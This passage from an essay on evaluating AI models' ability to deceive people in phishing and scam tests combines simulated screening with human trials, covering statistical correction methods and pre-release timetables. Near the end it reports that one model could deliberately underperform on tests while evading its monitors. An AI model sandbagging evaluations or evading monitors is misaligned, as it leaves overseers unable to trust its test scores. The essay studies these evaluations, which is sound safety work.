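The highest-scoring cells owe part of their scores to luck. If all 480 cells had a true success rate of 5% against the simulated target, about 50 of them would still score 10% or more in fifty conversations each. A team that sent these forward would be choosing by chance, and on a second run the cells' average score would fall to about 5%. Running fifty new conversations for each of the top 100 cells before the human study would remove much of the luck and cost about $2,750 at the earlier estimate.

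The same thing happens with human results. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain that the best result in an experiment is too high on average even when every individual result is unbiased, because choosing the maximum favors cells that were lucky. The usual remedy is to shrink each result toward the average:

corrected rate = average + *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²) × (observed rate − average)

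Here *t* is the spread of the true rates and *s* is the random error in each observed rate. Suppose the confirmed cells average 10%, their true rates have a spread of four percentage points, and the best cell has an observed rate of 22%. With 200 participants, the random error is about 2.1 points. The corrected rate is 19.4% with 200 participants and 15.6% with 50.

This can shrink an exceptional cell's result too much, which matters if that cell is the dangerous one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Meta that shrinks extreme results less. With 200 participants, it would estimate the 22% cell at about 20.8%.

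Reporting only the statistically significant cells exaggerates effects in the same way. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains that the exaggeration grows as a study's power falls. Significant estimates are too large by an average factor of about 1.1 at 80% power and over two at 20% power. A small confirmation study that reports only the lures with significant effects will therefore make them look much more dangerous than they are.

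Whether a team should correct its results depends on what it wants to know. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected results worked best for identifying the most effective treatment, but predicting its future performance often required a correction. So a team can pick its most dangerous lure from the raw human results, but should shrink that lure's compliance rate before publishing it, or measure it again on new people.

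### Where to draw the line

How many cells to test depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous one. A cell is worth testing if its chance of being dangerous, multiplied by the harm of missing a dangerous cell, is greater than the burden of a human trial. With a correlation of 0.45, the last of the 48 selected cells has a 12% chance of being dangerous. Stopping there makes sense only if missing a dangerous cell is no worse than running about nine human trials, most of them on cells that aren't dangerous.

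| Cost of a missed cell | Cells to test and dangerous cells caught, correlation 0.45 | Cells to test and dangerous cells caught, correlation 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human trials | 167 cells, 17 of 24 | 86 cells, 22 of 24 |
| 50 human trials | 318 cells, 22 of 24 | 122 cells, 23 of 24 |

If a wrong rejection is treated as being as bad as 50 extra trials, a weak simulator shrinks the human study by only a third, while a good one shrinks it by three quarters. How much weight to give a wrong rejection is a matter of judgment. It should probably get more weight when the developer will publish the model's weights, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

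According to *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, medical reviewers usually accept only a sensitivity of 95% or 100% from screening software, although some have considered values as low as 55%. To reach 95% sensitivity with a correlation of 0.45, a team would have to test about 340 of the 480 cells on people. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* acknowledges that some reviewers will stop earlier to save time or money, but recommends that they state the risk of having missed something. A team that tests 48 cells and finds nothing in an audit of 30 should likewise report that as many as 39 of the rejected cells could still be dangerous.

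## Can simulated and human results be combined into one estimate?

A team that tests 48 selected cells and audits 30 rejected ones has human results for 78 cells and simulated results for all 480. So far, the simulation has only helped choose which lures people see, but it can also contribute to the final estimate if the human results correct its errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for this, which gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are.

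### Correcting one click rate

Suppose an organization has 10,200 employees. Researchers pick 200 of them at random and send them a phishing email. A simulated target then plays each of the 10,200 employees, using the same kind of description for everyone, and either clicks or doesn't. The estimated click rate is:

estimate = *H* + *λ* × (*S*ₒ − *S*ₕ)

- *H* is the share of the 200 people who clicked, here 18%.
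- *S*ₕ is the simulated click rate for the same 200 people, here 30%.
- *S*ₒ is the simulated click rate for the other 10,000, here 28%.
- *λ* is the weight given to the simulation, here 0.4.

The estimate is 18% + 0.4 × (28% − 30%) = 17.2%.

The formula adjusts the estimate using the two-point gap between the simulated rates. This gap suggests that the 200 employees happened to be slightly more susceptible than their colleagues, so the formula lowers the estimate a little. The simulated target clicks far too often, but the formula does not use the 12-point gap between the simulated rate of 30% and the human rate of 18%.

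The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is. Because the researchers chose the 200 at random, the two simulated rates are equal on average across possible draws, so the bracket averages zero. *H* averages the true click rate, so the estimate does too. A simulated target that clicked on everything would score 100% in both groups and leave the estimate at 18%. One that clicked at random would add noise but no bias. Any single study can still be wrong by chance, and Hullman and colleagues find that researchers often overlook this.

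*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight. A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is approximately the correlation between real and simulated clicks, multiplied by the ratio of the real clicks' standard deviation to that of the simulated clicks. With a correlation of 0.45, this comes to 0.38, so 0.4 is about right. A weight of 1 would give an estimate of 16%, only about as precise as a study of 150 people without any simulation.

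According to *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), the original prediction-powered inference (PPI) method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians described in the 1970s.

### What the simulation adds

The effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision without the simulation. With unlimited simulated cases and the best weight, *n* people are worth:

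effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between what individuals do and what the simulator predicts they will do. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this is a limit when both outcomes are yes or no, as with clicks. In large samples, no other unbiased method can gain more from the same predictions.

| Correlation | Effective sample size of 200 people |
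|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 228 |
| 0.45 | 251 |
| 0.70 | 392 |
| 0.85 | 721 |

A correlation of 0.45 therefore adds about 25%. In the example, it reduces the margin of error from 5.3 percentage points to 4.8.

The outcome forecasters' correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 are a better guide for individuals than the 0.85 from the survey experiments. To reach 0.45 in the click example, the simulated target would have to click in about 71% of cases where the real employee clicks and only 19% of cases where the employee doesn't, which is a lot to expect from a description that gives someone's age and job title.

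Results with real data have been weaker. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) recommend studies that treat human responses as the gold standard and model predictions as extra, possibly informative observations. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most. This 13% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the effective sample size to only about 11,400.

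Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used 100 human answers to each of three US survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The four simulation methods were off by 35% to 86% on average without correction, and by 3% to 5% after correction with a tuned weight. The most precise method, which gave the model a summary of each person's earlier answers, increased the effective sample size by 14% for the diet question and 7% on average. The 14% increase again corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

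The tuned weights in that study averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. With the weight fixed at 1, the method added more noise than information, so the estimate from 100 human answers was only as precise as one from 57 to 68 human answers alone. The study used small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, so newer models might do better.

Planning examples can look much more favorable. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a software guide by van Loon and Kanopka (2026), gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. It recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 further cases, which would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,900 people alone. But the example uses invented data with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77. If the correlation were 0.35, the same mix would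 be as precise as about 1,090 people, not much better than spending the whole budget on 1,000 people.

Researchers also have to estimate the weight from the human data, which adds error. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for normally distributed outcomes, the tuned method beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.24 for 20.

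Using the same people to set the weight and to estimate the rate can also make confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labeled cases, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting addresses this by using each half of the sample to set the weight for the other half, but it raises the required correlation to 0.10 for 200 people and 0.35 for 20.

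A team that spreads its participants across the whole grid, with 20 per cell, would therefore gain little or nothing by tuning each cell's weight separately. It could instead set each cell's weight from the results in the other cells. The estimate would stay unbiased, because the weight wouldn't depend on the cell's own results.

### When only high scorers go forward

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human and simulated cases come from the same population. Employees drawn at random from a staff list meet this condition. But if researchers test 200 real retirees and simulate 10,000 invented ones, the bracketed term in the formula partly measures how the two groups differ. Researchers need to simulate real members of the target group, described in the same way as the participants.

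A tiered design usually breaks the condition when it selects cells. Suppose the team wants the average compliance rate across the grid. The simulated rates average 37% in the top 48 cells, 7% in the 432 rejected cells and 10% overall. In the top 48, people comply 15% of the time. With a weight of 1, the formula gives 15% + (10% − 37%) = −12%, which is impossible. A weight of 0.4 gives 4.2%, which looks reasonable but is no more trustworthy, because the formula still wrongly applies the top cells' large correction to the whole grid.

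Design-based supervised learning solves this problem with weights. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for projects in which a language model labels every document and experts label a sample. The researchers must know each document's chance of going to an expert, and that chance must be above zero. It can depend on the model's label, so researchers can favor high scorers as long as every case has some chance. For a phishing grid, each cell gets a corrected rate:

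corrected rate = *f* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *f*)

Here *f* is the simulated rate, *Y* is the human rate, and *π* is the cell's chance of selection for human testing. *R* is 1 if people tested the cell and 0 if they didn't. Since *R*/*π* averages 1 over many possible draws, the simulated rate cancels out and the corrected rate averages *Y*. (In the full method, *f* is the prediction of a model fitted to human results from other cases.)

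The top 48 cells were certain to go forward, so their *π* is 1 and their corrected rate is just the human rate. The random audit gives each rejected cell a chance of 30/432, or 6.9%, so the error in each audited cell counts 14.4 times. Suppose people comply 9% of the time in the audited cells, where the simulated rate is 8%. The average for the whole grid is then:

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × (7% + 9% − 8%) = 8.7%

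Weighting the human results without using the simulation would give 9.6%. Using the simulation lowers this estimate because the 30 audited cells scored one point higher in simulation than the rejected cells as a whole. Without an audit, the rejected cells would have no chance of selection, and no weighting could correct the estimate.

Even an accurate simulator's results need correcting. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulated examples, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

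An audit of 30 cells can estimate an average fairly well. If the gap between human and simulated rates varies by about seven points among the rejected cells, the margin of error for the grid is a little over two points. But a low average can hide dangerous attacks. If 24 cells have a compliance rate of 30% and the rest 8%, those 24 raise the average by only 1.1 points. The method also can't give a reliable rate for any particular untested cell, because that cell's "corrected" rate is still the simulated one.

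A correction that works for the whole grid may also be wrong for one target group. In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues' overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked but increased it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. A team that wants separate results for older people and office staff should therefore estimate a separate correction for each, which takes more human data. A correction learned from twelve attacker models is also not guaranteed to work for a thirteenth released later, because the new model's cells could not have been selected.

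A team that mainly wants an accurate average should favor the cells where it expects the simulator to be most wrong, which may not be those with the highest scores. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model's uncertainty to choose which cases people should label. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), the best chance of selecting a case is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. If the simulator is typically off by 20 points for one kind of lure and 5 points for another, cells with the first kind should be four times as likely to be tested with people. Since the team has to guess these errors in advance, the paper also develops a safer rule that does at least as well as uniform random selection.

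### Would the human results be enough?

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to correct a simulator would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. For a single lure, the human data alone would often be enough. Reducing a margin of error from 5.3 points to 4.8 rarely changes a conclusion and requires descriptions of thousands of people. In Krsteski and colleagues' study, the gains from combining simulated and human data also shrank as the number of human answers rose from 50 to 200.

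The case for combining the results is stronger when human data are expensive. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues that even modestly accurate predictions about individuals can help if they are cheap and plentiful and human answers are costly. Phishing tests fit this description, since every participant costs money and has to be deceived.

In the running example, testing 78 cells takes 15,600 participants. The team could get the same precision with about 1,900 fewer people if the correlation is 0.35, or about 3,200 fewer if it is 0.45. If the lures are single emails and the team has descriptions of 10,000 real people in each target group, simulating all their responses in the 78 cells would cost about $5,500, or less than $3 per participant saved. With ten-turn conversations, the same number of simulations would cost about $430,000, or at least $130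 per participant saved, so it would probably be cheaper to recruit the extra people.

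## Can both stages be finished before a model is released?

Recruiting people takes time, and a developer preparing a release may have only a few weeks. A team that starts planning when the model is ready will probably need about eight weeks for both stages. If an ethics board has already approved the method and volunteers have already signed up, a little over three weeks could be enough.

### How much time testers get

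The gap between a limited release and a general one can be short. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says a small group of trusted partners got early access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went to selected organizations first in September and to paying users within days. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access for outside software over the same few days, which someone automating a scam would want.

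A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because this access is for the government, a university team may get less time or none.

Developers can start earlier because they have unfinished versions of the model to test, but the final version may behave differently. Google ran its full biological and chemical weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran a few more on the final version to look for changes. Developers could do the same for deception by running the human study on an earlier version and repeating the simulated tests on the final one.

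### A timetable for one release

A release usually involves one new attacker model, so the running example shrinks from 480 cells to 40 (ten lures × four target groups). At fifty conversations per cell, the screen needs 2,000 conversations and costs about $1,100. If the six highest-scoring cells and four rejected cells, chosen at random as an audit, are then tested on people, the confirmation study needs 2,200 participants: 200 for each of the ten cells, plus 200 controls.

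If each conversation takes five minutes and fifty run at once, a screen of 2,000 conversations takes less than four hours. Checking the transcripts takes 100 hours at three minutes each, or two and a half days for five people.

The timetable below assumes that a nearly final model is ready on Monday, January 4, 2027. The times for ethics approval and recruitment are guesses and could vary a great deal.

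| Step | Starting from scratch | Protocol and volunteers ready | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and transcript checks | January 4–7 | January 4–7 | Calculated from the assumptions above |
| Choosing the cells | January 8 | January 8 | Assumption: one day |
| Ethics approval | January 11–February 5 | January 11 | Assumption: four weeks, or one day to confirm that the lures fit an approved protocol |
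| Recruitment | February 8–12 | None | Assumption: one working week |
| Seven-day trial | February 15–21 | January 12–18 | Length of the friendship study by Gressel and colleagues |
| Debriefing | February 22 | January 19 | Assumption: one day |
| Analysis | February 23–March 1 | January 20–26 | Assumption: five working days |

A 30-day window would end on February 3. The prepared team would have finished eight days before then, but the team that started from scratch would still be waiting for its ethics board. Neither team could finish within the 13 days between the two GPT-5.6 cards, even if it saved six days by replacing the seven-day trial with a single day of emails.

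Ethics approval makes the most difference. If it took one week instead of four, even the unprepared team could finish a one-day trial on February 2, with a day to spare, but a seven-day trial would still end five days too late.

The seven-day trial would also be hard to staff. At the friendship study's dropout rate, ten cells of 200 people would require about 2,900 volunteers, and reading their conversations every day would take a large team. More realistically, a developer would run one or two cells for a week and test the rest with single messages.

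Debriefing is easier to scale. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory comprehension quiz, none of which requires a staff member for each participant. That seems adequate after a short chat about supplements, but someone who has just learned that a friend they made over a week was an AI may need to talk to a person.

### What developers do now

Google has come closest to running both stages before a release. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework and said its new tests included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Two months later, it published results for both simulated and human users in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

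The simulated test counted how often Gemini used manipulative tactics on a chatbot that played the user. In the human study, 421 people talked to a chatbot and 189 read flashcards. A research ethics committee within Google DeepMind, staffed and chaired by outside academics, approved the study. Google relied mainly on the human results to judge whether the model had reached the company's danger level. The simulation was therefore a separate measurement and was not used to select what participants would see.

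Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the human study found no significant difference in how well the two models' tactics worked. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come near the alert threshold, at which the company would investigate further.

That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the study. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) report that the average odds of a change in belief roughly doubled from the older model to the newer one, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. The researchers think the newer model is probably more persuasive, and the data don't support a claim that the two are equally persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model and about 40% had changed their view, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference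 only if that difference was at least about nine percentage points. A developer in this position should publish the largest increase that its results can't exclude, since a small study can easily produce a finding of "no significant difference".

The much larger set of studies by Akbulut and colleagues appeared in March 2026, about four months after the release report.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still classes harmful manipulation as "exploratory". Google plans a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It plans to reassess later versions of that model only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety argument. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

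OpenAI took the opposite course. It stopped testing specifically for persuasion when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that persuasion did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company preferred to handle persuasion through usage rules, investigations of misuse and measures across society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but argues that OpenAI should still track it, at least as a research category.

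OpenAI's framework still includes social engineering in one research category, long-range autonomy. That category covers models that can carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". A model that only helps a criminal write better phishing emails wouldn't fall under it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation again. Its threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Phishing would still rarely reach it, because the losses are spread over many separate victims. OpenAI's definition of manipulation also focuses on elections and public opinion. A developer could follow such a framework carefully without measuring how many people its model can defraud.

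This document is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code and the act define harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. That seems to favor human studies, since a simulation can't show the effects on people. But OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

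The system cards that developers publish with new models contain some related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles requests to help commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but this measures only the model's willingness to help. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, describes an earlier version of that test, which used a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. One of its scenarios was a campaign to discourage people from voting. Such a test can show that a model is able to organize a campaign, but not how many voters would stay home. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, among the abilities the company assesses.

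### Ways to save time

An ethics board could approve a standing protocol that covers several releases. The researchers would agree on the kinds of lure, the stand-ins for harm, who may take part, and when a trial must stop. For each new model, the board would then only have to confirm that the chosen lures stay within those limits. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced the release of all the materials needed to repeat Google's human studies, and other teams could start from those. But a protocol written for text would not test a new model's voice calls, and Google still planned to extend its research to audio, video and AI agents. A new model may also make possible lures that the board has never approved.

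Recruiting a panel of volunteers in advance saves another week. Anyone who has already been debriefed will be harder to fool, so each release needs new people. At 2,200 volunteers per release, six releases a year would require 13,200. The panel also leaves out people who would never sign up for a study, and its members may grow wary if they know a test will come with the next big release.

The team can check the simulated target between releases, when nobody is waiting for the result. It would test an earlier model's lures on human participants, compare the results with the simulated scores, and correct the simulated stage before the next model arrives. This check wouldn't show whether the simulated target responds to a skill that earlier models lacked.

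The human trial can also continue while a few customers have the model. With 13 days of limited access, the prepared team in the timetable could begin its screen nine days before the first customers get the model and finish on the day of the general release. This works only if the developer decides beforehand what compliance rate would delay the wider release. Otherwise it will face strong pressure to explain away a bad result. The limited release provides little evidence about scams, because trusted partners are unlikely to commit them. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't use this method, because it can't withdraw them if the trial goes badly.

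### What a developer can claim after the screen

If the attacker model scores high against simulated targets, the developer should take precautions without waiting for the human results. It could restrict agents from sending messages in bulk, watch for accounts that write personalized emails to many strangers, or keep the release small. If the score turns out to be a false alarm, the developer can lift these restrictions later. Google already has a similar rule. If it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its danger levels, it applies safeguards as though the model had. OpenAI has done the same in the past.

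A low score doesn't justify the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two stages, with automated tests for every covered model and "deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, where more evidence is needed. If a model stays below the thresholds in the automated tests, OpenAI's safety advisers may decide that no further work is needed. This is reasonable when the automated test measures something an attacker needs. For instance, a model that knows very little virology is unlikely to help anyone make a virus. But a model could fool a person without being able to fool a simulated target.

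The attacker model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in tests without its monitors detecting it when researchers pushed the model to evade them. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms on its own, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor. But the finding makes a low score from such a model harder to trust.

After the screen alone, a developer could fairly write, "In 2,000 simulated conversations, the model succeeded 3% of the time, about as often as its predecessor. We have not yet tested it on people." That result would not justify claiming that the model poses a low risk of fraud. Even if the model never succeeded in a cell's fifty conversations, its true success rate against that simulated target would only probably be below 6%, and the result would put no limit on the rate among people.

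Finishing the human stage supports a stronger claim about the ten cells tested with people, but only a weak one about the others. Even if the audit of four of the 34 rejected cells finds nothing dangerous, as many as 17 of the 34 could still be dangerous.

### Should a release wait for a human trial?

OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring has some merit. An influence operation needs fake accounts, money and an audience as well as a persuasive model, and a week of laboratory testing reproduces few of these. King also cautions that behavior in Google's controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside them. Criminals will try thousands of lures that no research team thought of, and monitoring can catch some of them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse, including scams and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and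 August 2026.

The harm may also build up slowly enough for a developer to respond. Google gives the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation as one reason not to demand very costly security for models capable of it. By that reasoning, a month's delay in getting results from human participants matters less for manipulation than for a biological weapon.

But monitoring can't replace a human trial. A developer can see that someone used its model to write 5,000 emails, but usually not how many recipients sent money. Evidence from monitoring also arrives late. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, so the cases provide little evidence of how well its strongest models deceive people. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor people who run it on their own machines.

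The objection is strongest for election campaigns, where a small trial leaves out most of what determines success. It is weaker for phishing and investment scams, where one person decides whether to comply and a study can count those decisions. To test these scams, a prepared team needs 16 days for a trial of single messages, or 22 days for one with a week of conversation. A developer that can't wait that long could run the simulated screen, restrict the riskiest uses, and lift the restrictions only once it has the results from human participants.
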